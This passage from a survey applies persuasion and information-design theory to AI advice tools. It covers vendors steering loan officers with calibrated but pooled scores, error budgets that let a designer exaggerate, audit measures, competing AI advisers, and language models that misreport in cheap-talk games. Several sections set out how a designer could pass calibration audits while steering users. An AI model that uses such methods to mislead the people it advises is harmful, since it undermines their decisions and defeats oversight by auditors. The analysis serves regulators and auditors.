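Fréchette and colleagues tested this model on 384 New York University students. A computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. The sender chose how often to send each message for each color, and the receiver saw this announced rule but not any later revision. In some sessions the sender could send any message, while in others the sender could only name the true color or send a neutral message. Everyone knew whether the chance that the announced rule would apply was 20,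 80 or 100 percent.

The researchers measured how informative the senders were by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make from their messages. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless, and 1 means they fully revealed the color.

| Messages | | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must be true or neutral | Predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
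| | Observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Can be false | Predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, greater commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. At 80 percent commitment with unrestricted messages, the rules senders announced before learning the color had an informativeness of 0.43, and the rules they switched to in private afterward had 0.02.

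The last column shows the largest departure from the theory. A fully committed sender should be equally informative whether or not he can lie, but the students revealed more than twice as much when they had to be truthful. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *commitment blindness*. About 30 percent of the strategies in the 80 percent sessions looked like those of senders with no commitment. These senders always sent "red" when they could lie and revealed the color when they couldn't. A designer who uses an algorithm to find the best policy would be less likely to make this mistake, so the students' behavior probably understates what a self-interested designer could do with commitment.

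The receivers' behavior is more relevant to people who use advice tools. When commitment was complete, receivers guessed red more often as the announced rule made the message stronger evidence for red. When commitment was only 20 percent, they mostly ignored the announced rule, as they should have. But few followed Bayes' rule exactly. Many wanted more than the minimum evidence, so a sender would have earned the most by giving more information than the theory recommends. Receivers also knew exactly how far to trust the announcement, which software vendors do not tell their users.

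### Reading silence

Unraveling requires people to treat silence as bad news, and in experiments many don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders held verifiable information and could reveal it or say nothing. They revealed favorable information and hid the rest. How much they hid closely tracked what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been shown.

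Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, extended this game to test whether a partial disclosure is easier to see through. In one version, the sender had a secret number from 1 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess as high as possible, while the receiver wanted to guess correctly. In the other, the sender had two such numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. A receiver who sees only one number should suspect that the hidden one is low, much as an officer might wonder why the tool shows an applicant's rent but not his bank balance.

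Senders expected receivers to be more skeptical when the sender had two numbers. They revealed 33.4 percent of the 1s and 2s in that version, compared with 16.5 percent when they had only one number. But receivers were no more skeptical. When a number was missing in either version, they guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, although the disclosure rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged roughly 2. The senders disclosed more because they misjudged receivers. A vendor who trained his policy on how people actually respond would not make that mistake, so he would lack this reason to disclose.

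People do better when they know how much evidence the sender had to choose from, though still not well enough. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the two-item example with 414 students. The sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. Balls marked A made up 45 percent of the red urn and 10 percent of the yellow one. The sender wanted the receiver to think the urn was red, and could show her one ball or, in other sessions, up to three. He had 10 balls to choose from, 50, or only as many as he could show, and the receiver knew which.

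An A from a sender with a single ball implies an 82 percent chance that the urn is red, and receivers' average guess was exactly 82. A sender with 50 balls almost always has an A to show, whatever the urn. If every such sender showed his best ball, an A would tell the receiver almost nothing, and she should guess about 50. The average guess was 64. Part of the gap was justified, because not every sender picked his best ball when the urn was yellow. Compared with the best response to what senders actually did, receivers discounted for selection by about two thirds to four fifths of the necessary amount.

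Senders also used more of their allowance when they had more balls to choose from. When they could show every ball they had, they revealed only about 65 percent as many as they were allowed to. With 50 balls to choose from, they showed nearly the maximum, because they could fill it with good news. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of items would do little in such cases. Requiring an advice tool to always show something has the same problem. Under the vendor's policy of showing one of ten items, the naive officer almost never sees a blank screen and is wrong two thirds of the time.

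In the sessions where senders could show three balls out of 50, 17 percent of them showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow, and earned less as a result. Farina and colleagues call these senders *deception averse*. They made messages more informative than the theory predicts. An algorithm that maximizes approvals would not hold back in this way unless its designer built in that limit.

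### When the designer means well

A designer who shares the person's goal can also do harm by misjudging how that person interprets what the screen shows. Guo and Spiess compare sophisticated and naive users of software that highlights items in a file. Only the sophisticated users learn anything from which item the tool highlights.

Suppose a file contains two numbers, and the tool can show only one of them. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The user tries to guess both numbers, and her loss is the sum of her squared errors. The designer could have the tool show the first number if the sum of the two is odd, and the second otherwise. A sophisticated user who sees that the first number is 1 knows that the second must be 0, since 1 + 9 would be even. She can always work out both numbers this way. A naive user who sees the same 1 guesses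 4.5 for the second number, halfway between 0 and 9. Her average loss under this policy is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the tool always showed her the second number. By making the larger number as large as they like, Guo and Spiess show that there is no limit to how badly a policy designed for sophisticated users can serve naive ones. They also show that a policy designed for naive users can fall arbitrarily far short of what sophisticated users could have achieved.

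Sometimes it is best to show a naive user nothing. Suppose an applicant may have a problem with his rent record or his bank record, but never both, and the three possibilities (neither, rent, bank) are equally likely. The tool can show at most one record. If one has a problem, the tool should show that record. If neither does, showing the clean rent record raises the naive officer's estimate of a bank problem from 1/3 to 1/2. Her squared error is slightly smaller if the screen stays blank. A sophisticated officer does even better under this policy, because she knows that a blank screen means neither record has a problem.

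Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive user. In their model a sophisticated user does at least as well as a naive one under any policy, so the naive user's result is a guaranteed minimum. The best policy for a naive user is also easy to compute when the tool can show only a few items. Finding the best policy for sophisticated users is NP-hard even if the tool shows a single item, so nobody knows an efficient general method. But the recommendation is for designers who want the user to be right. The fee-earning vendor would also want to design for naive officers, and under his policy they do worse than with no tool.

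The researchers tried several policies in a simulation with 1,521 homes from the Minneapolis–St. Paul area and 44 characteristics of each, including its market value. A simulated naive buyer saw some of the characteristics and estimated the rest. The tool could not show the value itself. They scaled the buyer's error so that it was 1 if she saw nothing.

| What the buyer sees | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
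| The same ten characteristics for every home | 0.39 |
| All 43 characteristics other than the value | 0.24 |
| Ten characteristics chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| As many as help, chosen for each home (typically 25) | 0.13 |

Ten well-chosen facts about a home were more useful to the buyer than all 43. The program had each home's market value and picked the facts that would lead a buyer who took them at face value to the most accurate estimate. A seller could run the same search with an inflated price as its target. The facts he showed would all be true, and the buyer could not tell from the screen which target the program had used.

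Knowing the selection rule didn't always help, either. Guo and Spiess also simulated a sophisticated buyer, who used a statistical model of the housing market to draw inferences from the program's choice of facts. On artificial homes generated from that model, her error after seeing one fact was 0.34, compared with 0.42 for the naive buyer. On the real homes, her error was 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the naive buyer. Guo and Spiess attribute this to the model's poor fit to real homes. So a person who knows how a tool chooses what to show her can still misread its choices if her beliefs about the cases are wrong.

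## Does calibrated advice rule out steering?

The naive officer went wrong because she took a favorable item to mean a 56 percent chance of repayment, when only 48 percent of applicants with one repaid. A regulator could prevent this mistake by requiring the vendor to display a calibrated probability. An inspector could check the tool against a list of predictions and outcomes, without knowing the vendor's policy. But a vendor can meet this requirement perfectly and still steer the officer, because pooled assessments are calibrated too.

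### Pooling passes the test

Suppose an AI estimates the chance of repayment for 1,000 loan applications, and a loan officer approves each one that the screen shows at 70 percent or higher. The vendor earns a fee on each approval. It reports "70 percent" for every application the AI puts at 90 or 60 percent, and for 80 of the 200 applications at 20 percent. It reports the other 120 as 20 percent.

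| AI assessment | Applications | Repaid | Reported | Decision with exact score | Decision with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 70% | approve | approve |
| 60% | 400 | 240 | 70% | reject | approve |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 70% | reject | approve |
| 20% | 120 | 24 | 20% | reject | reject |

Of the 880 applicants shown with a score of 70, 616 repay, exactly 70 percent. The reports are perfectly calibrated, but the officer approves 880 applications instead of 400. If she gains 3 from each repaid loan and loses 7 on each default, exact scores would have earned her 800, while the vendor's reports earn her nothing. The vendor also shows a 70 for 80 applicants whose chance of repaying he estimates at 20 percent. Calibration allows this because it concerns only the repayment rate among all applicants given the same score.

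Any honest scheme about a yes-or-no question can be rewritten as a forecast by replacing each signal with the probability it justifies. The prosecutor could report "50 percent likely to be guilty" for 60 defendants and "0 percent" for the other 40, and be perfectly calibrated. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, prove that every signaling scheme corresponds to a perfectly calibrated predictor with the same distribution of beliefs, and vice versa. Requiring calibration therefore rules out none of the honest schemes that the prosecutor, the bank and the vendor used earlier.

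### What calibration guarantees

A person has *swap regret* if she would have done better by following some fixed substitution, such as rejecting whenever the screen said 70 percent. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) proves that a predictor is calibrated if and only if people who take its predictions at face value have no swap regret, whatever decision they face. One such substitution is to ignore the screen and always act the same way, so a person who trusts a calibrated tool does at least as well on average as she would without it. Calibration gives this protection even to people who know nothing about the policy, not only to sophisticated receivers.

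Calibration doesn't guarantee that the tool tells its users anything useful. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who always reports how often an event happens overall, which can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to do. Here the vendor would report 64 percent for everyone, and the officer would reject everyone.

If the designer knows what decision the person faces, a weaker condition is enough. A predictor has *decision calibration* if its predictions are right on average among the cases that lead to each action. Suppose a tool reports 75 percent for 100 loan applicants of whom 85 repay, and 85 percent for another 100 of whom 75 repay. Both numbers are wrong, but an officer with a threshold of 70 percent approves all 200 applicants, and 160 of them repay, which matches the average report of 80 percent. An officer with a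 threshold of 80 percent would approve only the second group, which repays less often. According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), decision calibration is the minimal condition under which taking the forecast at face value is the safest policy in the worst case.

Tang and colleagues show that decision calibration, the weaker condition, gives the designer no extra power, since he can turn any decision-calibrated predictor into a fully calibrated one without lowering his own payoff. A designer rarely knows the true distribution of cases, but their algorithm lets him steer without it by training a predictor on past cases to maximize his payoff, subject to decision calibration. With enough data, he does nearly as well as a sender who knows the distribution and chooses among the same predictors. The amount of data he needs doesn't depend on how many kinds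 of application there could be, but the algorithm's guarantee requires 16 times as many cases to halve the shortfall.

### Calibration in place of commitment

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a forecaster who makes no commitment and faces the same receiver repeatedly. In each period, the receiver checks whether past forecasts match past outcomes, within a margin of error that shrinks over time. If they match, he takes the new forecast at face value; otherwise, the forecaster is penalized for that period.

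| Forecasts | When the forecaster gives the higher number | When the forecaster gives the lower number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Says 80%, rains on 4 of 5 days | Says 20%, rains on 1 of 5 days | Pass |
| Coarse | Says 60%, rains on 3 of 5 days | Says 40%, rains on 2 of 5 days | Pass |
| Extreme | Says 100%, rains on 4 of 5 days | Says 0%, rains on 1 of 5 days | Fail |

They prove that if the penalty is high enough and the statistics of the process don't drift over time, the forecaster's best long-run average payoff equals a committed sender's. A calibration test can therefore substitute for commitment. In the two-item file example, the cheap-talking vendor got no approvals from a sophisticated officer. With a strict calibration test, he could get the same 52.5 percent as under a published policy, and she would be no more accurate than before. The naive officer would be right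 70 percent of the time instead of 30.

A forecaster can prefer vague forecasts even when it isn't selling anything. In another of their examples, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5 or 95 percent. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site looking for more information. For some weights on these two goals, the platform does best by always reporting either 15 or 85 percent. To stay calibrated, it must report 85 percent on one in nine of the days when it knows the chance is 5 percent.

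Calibration isn't evidence of expertise either. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can still make calibrated forecasts of it.

A receiver who learns from experience instead of testing the sender's calibration can do worse. Suppose he tracks which action has had the best payoff after each message and chooses that action. Jain and Perchet construct a case in which the sender says "low" when the chance of an event is 20 percent and "high" when it is 80 percent, then swaps the two words halfway through. The receiver's record changes slowly, so he keeps acting on the old meanings. The sender's average payoff rises from 2, the most he could get with calibrated forecasts, to about 2.5. The receiver's average payoff is 5, which he could have gotten without any messages, compared with 6.4 if the words had kept their meaning.

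### A small budget of error

No real tool is perfectly calibrated, so a regulator has to allow some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how a self-interested designer would use that allowance. They measure it by *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between what the tool reports and what happens:

ECE = sum over all reports p of (share of cases with report p) × |p − κ(p)|

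Here κ(p) is the fraction of cases with report p in which the event occurs. Suppose the event has a 30 percent chance in half of all cases and a 90 percent chance in the other half. A tool that reports 40 percent for the first half and 70 percent for the second is off by 10 points on the first and 20 on the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 15 points.

In their model, the person trusts any tool whose ECE is within a fixed budget. With a budget of 2 points, the vendor in the loan example can report 70 percent for 120 of the weakest applicants instead of 80. The officer now approves 920 applications, of which 624 (67.8 percent) repay, and she loses 200. With a budget of 6 points, the vendor can report 70 percent for everyone, and she loses 600. The budget does limit her loss. Feng and Tang cite a 2024 result by Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu that miscalibration never lowers a person's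 payoff by more than twice the ECE when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Scaled to the officer's stakes, the limit is 400 for a budget of 2 points.

Feng and Tang's main theorem describes the best use of the budget when the designer's payoff depends only on the number he reports. The highest predictions are too high, the lowest are too low, and those in the middle are exact, though either the overstated or the understated range can be empty. The vendor gains nothing from a report below the truth, so he overstates only the highest predictions. A platform that benefits from sounding decisive in both directions would also understate the lowest ones.

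This pattern arises because pooling uses none of the error budget but can only bring reports closer together. Pushing them further apart than the AI's assessments does use the budget, so he saves it for that. He also uses it where each point of error raises his payoff the most, so every exaggerated prediction in the best policy brings him the same extra payoff per point of error.

Neural networks often show the same pattern of errors, and Feng and Tang suggest that their theorem explains it if the training objective is treated as the designer's payoff. The analogy is loose because training objectives normally depend on the outcome as well as the prediction, and Feng and Tang acknowledge that their simplified payoff may not cover such objectives. Since neural networks often make these errors, an inspector can't treat exaggeration at both ends as proof of steering.

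A larger ECE budget can also help the user. Suppose a broker's model puts the chance that a stock will rise at either 75 or 25 percent, equally often. An investor can hold, make a small trade or make a large one. A small trade earns 2 if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, and a large one earns 3 or loses 7. She therefore makes a small trade when she is at least 60 percent sure of the direction and a large one when she is at least 80 percent sure. The broker earns 1 if she holds, nothing on a small trade and 3 on a large one. If he must be perfectly calibrated, he reports 50 percent every day, so she holds and gains nothing. With a budget of 5 points, he reports 80 and 20 percent, and she makes large trades that earn her 0.5 on average. She would earn 0.75 on average from small trades if he reported the true probabilities, but she still does better than when he reports 50 percent. Feng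 and Tang prove with a different example that the user's payoff can rise with the budget over some range.

### Finding the designer's best predictor

If the regulator limits either the average error or the largest error, the designer can find his exact best predictor with a linear program, in time polynomial in the number of kinds of case and of actions. For other ways of averaging errors, such as the root mean square, Feng and Tang give a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close to the best payoff as the designer likes. They leave open whether an efficient exact method exists for those measures.

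The linear program works because the problem is equivalent to persuading a biased receiver. This receiver sees a signal, works out the correct probability from the policy, and then shifts it by an amount the sender chooses for that signal. The average size of the shifts cannot exceed the budget. An officer who trusts a "70 percent" that is really 67.8 behaves like one who knows the policy, calculates 67.8 and shifts it up to 70. Any predictor within the budget corresponds to such a scheme with the same payoffs, and vice versa.

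The translation lets the designer use plain recommendations, as in the courtroom example. He can still merge signals that lead to the same action, because merging never increases the total bias, so he needs only one signal per action. This reduces a search over every possible set of numbers to a small problem. Recommendations can fail with other biases, such as the officer's squaring of probabilities, but they work here because the bias is a simple shift within a fixed total.

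### What an auditor would have to measure

An auditor who ranked tools by calibration error alone would reward designers for hiding information. Suppose a truthful tool gives 1,000 applicants 1,000 slightly different scores. Each score applies to one person, who either repays or doesn't, so a correct 60 percent is off by 40 or 60 points. A tool that reports 64 percent for everyone would typically be off by a point or two. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that all the established measures of calibration error have this problem, whatever the sample size, and offers a new one designed to avoid it. For forecasts made one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that any measure that meets a very weak standard for telling calibrated reports from miscalibrated ones will sometimes give a strategic forecaster a lower expected error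 than a truthful one.

The auditor therefore also needs to measure how much of the AI's information reaches the user. One simple measure is *resolution*, which is how much outcome frequencies vary across reports. In the loan example, the vendor's reports keep about 40 percent of the variance in the AI's assessments. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) points out that a single number can't capture the whole distribution. Unless one set of calibrated judgments is a mean-preserving spread of the other, which set is more useful depends on the decision.

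Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, propose a measure that covers every yes-or-no prediction task. The *informativeness gap* is the most anyone could gain by using one predictor instead of another, over all decisions in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes. For two calibrated predictors, it is twice the largest difference between the areas under their cumulative distribution functions. These are the same areas that define a mean-preserving contraction. Miscalibrated predictors need a correction, which the auditor can estimate from predictions and outcomes. The table applies the measure to four tools built on the same AI.

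| Reports for assessments of 90, 60 and 20% | ECE | Informativeness gap from the AI's assessments | Officer's gain per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 60 and 20% | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 88, 58 and 22% | 2 points | 0.016 | 800 |
| The vendor's 70 and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 64% for everyone | 0 | 0.208 | 0 |

Ranking the tools by calibration error alone would put the second one last, although it serves the officer as well as the exact scores do. Feng and colleagues found a similar conflict in practice when they tested four language models on forecasts of weather and Bitcoin prices. Several common recalibration methods lowered a model's ECE but made its forecasts less useful for decisions on a substantial share of the tasks.

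A large gap doesn't prove bad intent, since a designer may pool scores to correct a user's mistakes. The gap also measures the worst case over all decisions, so a particular officer may lose much less.

Finding the right benchmark is the harder problem. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a better AI is one whose assessments are more spread out, so the vendor's two reports look exactly like honest reports from a weaker AI that can only sort applicants into two groups. An auditor can't tell these cases apart from the displayed predictions and outcomes, and needs the tool's logs to see the assessments from before the policy changed them. Even logs may not be enough if the designer trained the predictor for his own payoff from the start, as in Tang and colleagues' algorithm, because the tool may never compute an undistorted assessment. The auditor would then have to train a separate predictor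 on the same data, for accuracy alone, and compare the two.

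## What changes when AI advisers converse and people can consult several?

A rival vendor, like an auditor, is a check on a vendor who steers loan officers, because an officer who can compare two tools may not have to trust either. The tools may also be language models that she can question, instead of screens that show a score or nothing.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina and colleagues, revised February 2026) models both changes together. Several AI companies each commit to a *conversation rule*, which gives the probability of every possible reply to every possible conversation so far. The rule includes the company's refusal policy, so an adviser can still stay silent. The user learns all the rules, decides what to ask each adviser, and then acts. An officer using such an AI can tell it what she noticed in the interview, which she can't do with a risk score. Each company chooses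 its rule knowing how the user will respond. Collina and colleagues study the game's *Nash equilibria*, the sets of rules from which no single company would gain by switching.

### Rivals whose biases cancel

Their central assumption is *market alignment*. Let u be the user's payoff and U₁ to Uₖ the companies' payoffs. Market alignment holds with error ε if there are a constant c and non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ, adding up to 1, such that for every action and every state

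|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

No single company has to share the user's goals. In the paper's main example, a doctor consults medical AIs that each favor one manufacturer's drugs. Suppose there are three drugs, each made by a different manufacturer, and each AI's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if its own sponsor makes the prescribed drug. The average of the three payoffs is then the patient's benefit plus 0.1 for every drug. That constant doesn't affect which drug is best, so ε is zero.

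If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the bonus does vary. The average payoff favors prescribing a drug over prescribing nothing by 0.1, which exceeds the ε of 0.05. Competition can cancel each sponsor's preference for its own drug, but not a preference they all share.

The loan desk works the same way. As before, assessments are uniform between 0 and 1 and the officer's threshold is 0.7. One vendor wants her to approve everything above 0.55, and another wants her to approve only above 0.85. Either vendor alone would reduce her gain per application by a quarter from the 0.045 she gets under full disclosure. But the average of their thresholds is 0.7, so market alignment holds exactly.

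Suppose she tests both tools and adopts the better one. If the lenient vendor's tool recommends approval above 0.55, the strict vendor can get her to switch by offering a cutoff of 0.84. She slightly prefers that cutoff, and he does much better than if she had adopted the lenient tool. The lenient vendor can then win her back with 0.57. Each vendor keeps moving towards her threshold until one of them offers 0.7, and then neither can offer her a better tool.

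This bidding requires some vendors with thresholds above hers and others with thresholds below it. If every vendor earns a fee on approvals, all their thresholds are below her 0.7, so no weighted average of them reaches it. If the strictest vendor has a threshold of 0.65, he can always get her to choose him by offering a cutoff of 0.65. She then gains at least 0.044, but no rival has a reason to offer her more.

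### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove a guarantee for each of three ways the user might deal with the advisers. All three guarantees assume market alignment and hold in every equilibrium.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Most she can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all the advisers and decides as well as possible | A perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to her best action | 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned adviser |
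| Reports her honest estimates in every round, then usually but not always picks the best action | What she knows and what the AI knows are substitutes, so learning one makes the other less useful | 2ε compared with knowing everything, plus losses from imperfect estimates and choices |
| Tests the advisers and then uses only the best one | None | 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned adviser |

Suppose a user who picks one adviser does worse than the guarantee. Any company could then win her by offering the rule that a perfectly aligned company would choose, and the result would be the same whichever company offered it. In equilibrium no company gains from making this offer, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise. But that average matches her own payoff to within ε, so the offer could raise her payoff by at most 2ε, which contradicts the supposition.

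When a user questions all the advisers, the same argument works only if it doesn't matter which company switches. Collina and colleagues therefore assume that an aligned adviser could show her the best action, and that she would then take it no matter who told her.

The guarantee for the honest reporter has little practical value. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and she has two options, the formula requires more than 10²¹ rounds of conversation to keep the loss from imperfect choices and the main error term below 0.1 each. This is a worst-case bound. Real conversations would probably settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

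Hearing several advisers may not help if they ignore each other. In another example from the paper, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and a judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor's and defense attorney's payoffs add up to hers. Suppose each lawyer acts as if the judge heard only him. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defense attorney sends the message "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Out of 90 defendants, the judge acquits all 30 who are innocent and 30 of the 60 who are guilty. She is right 60 times, the same as if she had convicted everyone. A prosecutor who took the defense attorney into account would reveal who is guilty and win the other 30 convictions. When the lawyers take each other into account, the judge is right about every defendant in every equilibrium.

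### How plausible is market alignment?

Collina and colleagues tested the assumption on language models. They had GPT-4.1 write 100 variations of an instruction to judge ethical scenarios by common sense, and had a smaller model rate 1,000 scenarios under each variation. The ratings under the original instruction stood in for the user's. The best weighted combination of the variations had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single variation. For movie ratings, where the target was real viewers' average rating, the reduction was about 71 percent. A plain average did worse on the movies than the best single variation, so the weights matter. The theorems require only that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them.

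In a third test, on opinion polls, weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers better than the best single model did. However, all three tests measure average error, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states, so these figures may make the guarantees look stronger than they are.

The researchers also computed the equilibria of small games in which a user picks one of up to six advisers. Her payoff never fell below the guarantee and usually exceeded it. In most cases, adding a second adviser raised her payoff significantly.

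### When competition reveals less

These results describe what happens in equilibrium, but companies may never reach one. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies senders who observe the same state and signal independently. A single sender can find his best scheme with a linear program. With even one rival, finding the best response to the rival's scheme is NP-hard, and so is finding a response very close to the best. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, which puts it among problems that always have a solution but no known efficient method for finding it.

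Full revelation by every sender is an equilibrium, because no sender can then keep the receiver from learning the truth by hiding it. Other equilibria may exist. In randomly generated games, Hossain and colleagues used a neural network to find *local equilibria*, from which no sender gains by a small change, and these typically gave the senders higher payoffs than full revelation did. This is consistent with the theorems of Collina and colleagues, because random payoffs will rarely satisfy market alignment and, at a local equilibrium, a sender may still gain from a larger change.

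Earlier guarantees of full disclosure also rest on strong conditions. Yachbes and Tardos cite a 2017 paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica that gives conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones, in a model where each sender can correlate his signal with the others'. Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui proved that senders with directly opposed interests reveal everything in every equilibrium, provided their payoffs meet a technical condition. According to Collina and colleagues, that condition requires the receiver to have a different best action in every state. If a loan officer can only approve or reject, the condition fails once there are three possible scores. But she doesn't need to distinguish two scores that both call for approval, so competing senders can hide that difference without harming her decisions.

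*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the analysis to many users with different goals. If companies can tailor what they reveal to each user, competition for each user forces them to reveal everything. The paper compares this finding with a 1988 result by Thisse and Vives, in which rivals who can set a separate price for each customer drive prices down to cost. In the example by Harris and colleagues, by contrast, a single sender used an accurate model of the receiver to remove her whole gain.

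### A second opinion that the adviser can predict

An officer may also consult something outside the market for loan tools, such as a chatbot on her phone. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) model an adviser who can predict the chatbot's recommendation, because he can ask it himself, but doesn't know whether the officer will.

Suppose the bank wants its officer to set a credit limit of $10,000, which is also her own first guess, and the chatbot would recommend $7,000. She gives equal weight to her guess, the bank's recommendation and, if she asks for it, the chatbot's. The formula Liu and Sinchaisri derive gives the bank's best recommendation:

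| Chance that she asks the chatbot | Bank recommends | Limit if she doesn't ask | Limit if she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | $10,000 | – |
| 50% | $10,923 | $10,462 | $9,308 |
| 100% | $13,000 | – | $10,000 |

If the bank is certain that she will ask the chatbot, it exaggerates enough to offset the chatbot's effect completely. The bank misses its target only when it is unsure whether she will ask, and in this example its expected loss is greatest when the chance that she will is 60 percent. That loss always increases as she trusts the chatbot more, relative to her own guess and the bank's advice.

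Even if everyone seeks a second opinion, it therefore gives no protection when the adviser can predict it. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the adviser can offset only the part he foresees, so unpredictable advice does limit him. The model also assumes that the officer never asks why the bank recommended $13,000. A sophisticated officer who knew the bank's rule could correct for the exaggeration.

The same tactic can help her if the bank wants an accurate decision and the chatbot is wrong. Liu and Sinchaisri tested this case in a forecasting game with 69 participants from a university course. The participants made a first forecast, saw prearranged numbers labeled as coming from a workplace AI, a personal AI or both, and then revised their forecast. When they saw both, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the workplace AI and 0.28 to the personal AI.

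In one set of rounds, the workplace AI's number was as far from the truth as the personal AI's, but on the other side. People would have been exactly right if they had ignored their own guesses and weighted the two AIs equally. The average error was 24.9 with this correction and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In other rounds, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it 51 percent of the time when the code had four characters, and 20 percent when it had ten and they had eight seconds to type it. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice, and three always did. An adviser who could tell these people apart would be much less uncertain than the averages imply.

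### Advice that isn't true

In persuasion theory, a sender whose payoff is strictly convex in the receiver's belief reveals everything, so a developer could try to train an AI to be open by giving it such a payoff. But a developer who can choose the AI's payoff and can tell when it withholds information could simply penalize it for doing so. Getting the AI to tell the truth is harder, and the theory can't help with that because it assumes that signals are honest. A capable AI might also influence a judge by means other than evidence, so that she no longer updates by Bayes' rule.

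*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested language models as senders in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, which permits lies. The sender knows a number and wants the receiver to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount, the bias. In theory, the sender should be vague, because the receiver would expect precise messages to be exaggerated. With the baseline instructions, the models reported the true number plus the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

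With Llama left out, the models scored 0.815 on average at a bias of 0.12, on a scale where 1 means that the messages fully reveal the number. The theory predicts 0.183. Unlike the prosecutor's statements, which were true but incomplete, the models' statements were false but still revealed the number. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the exact number, but one who takes the report at face value does what the sender wants.

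### Wording that changes beliefs

In the standard theory, a message matters only through how often the sender sends it in each state. If a prosecutor uses "convict" and "the evidence is damning" for the same defendants, the two messages have the same effect on the judge. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the sender first chooses a *framing*, such as a slogan or a style of argument, which doesn't depend on the state but shifts the receiver's prior. The sender then sends signals as usual, and the receiver updates from the shifted prior.

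A small shift in a judge's prior can change her verdicts. Suppose 33 percent of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor recommends conviction for all of them and for half of the innocent. The judge convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. With a prior of 0.33, she puts that chance at just under 50 percent after a recommendation, so she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's style of argument moves her prior to one third, she reaches exactly 50 percent and convicts everyone he recommends, about two thirds of defendants.

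Framing also removes the protections that the theory gives a sophisticated receiver. In the original courtroom example, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Suppose the prosecutor's language raises the judge's prior probability of guilt to 0.4. He can then recommend convicting all the guilty defendants and two thirds of the innocent ones, and she will convict about 77 instead of 60. She is right about 53 times, compared with 70 if she had heard nothing.

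When the sender can't change his signaling scheme, for example because a regulator has fixed it, finding the best framing is NP-hard. A slight error in predicting a framing's effect can also ruin the result, as the judge's jump from no convictions to two thirds suggests. Dütting and colleagues show that the problem is easier when the sender can choose both the framing and the scheme, because small errors then do him little harm. They used language models to estimate how a slogan changes consumers' beliefs and to search for better slogans.

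### States nobody has listed

The theory also requires a list of possible states before the sender chooses a scheme. The designer of a show-or-withhold policy can provide one, because the designer knows which assessments the AI can give. The requirement is a serious obstacle for an adviser that answers open questions. If a user asks how much Apple's share price will rise next week, the states could be combinations of relevant facts, such as how many iPhones the company sold last quarter. For most questions, nobody could list all the combinations or agree on their prior probabilities. The model of competing advisers has the same limitation, since it assumes that everyone knows how likely each state is and what each party would observe in it.

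### Language models as senders and receivers

Some researchers apply Bayesian persuasion to text to measure how persuasive a language model is. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses 475 claims from debate websites and earlier persuasion studies. One model argues for each claim, and another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The gain from persuasion is the average movement towards support.

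| Sender | Gain after one message | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
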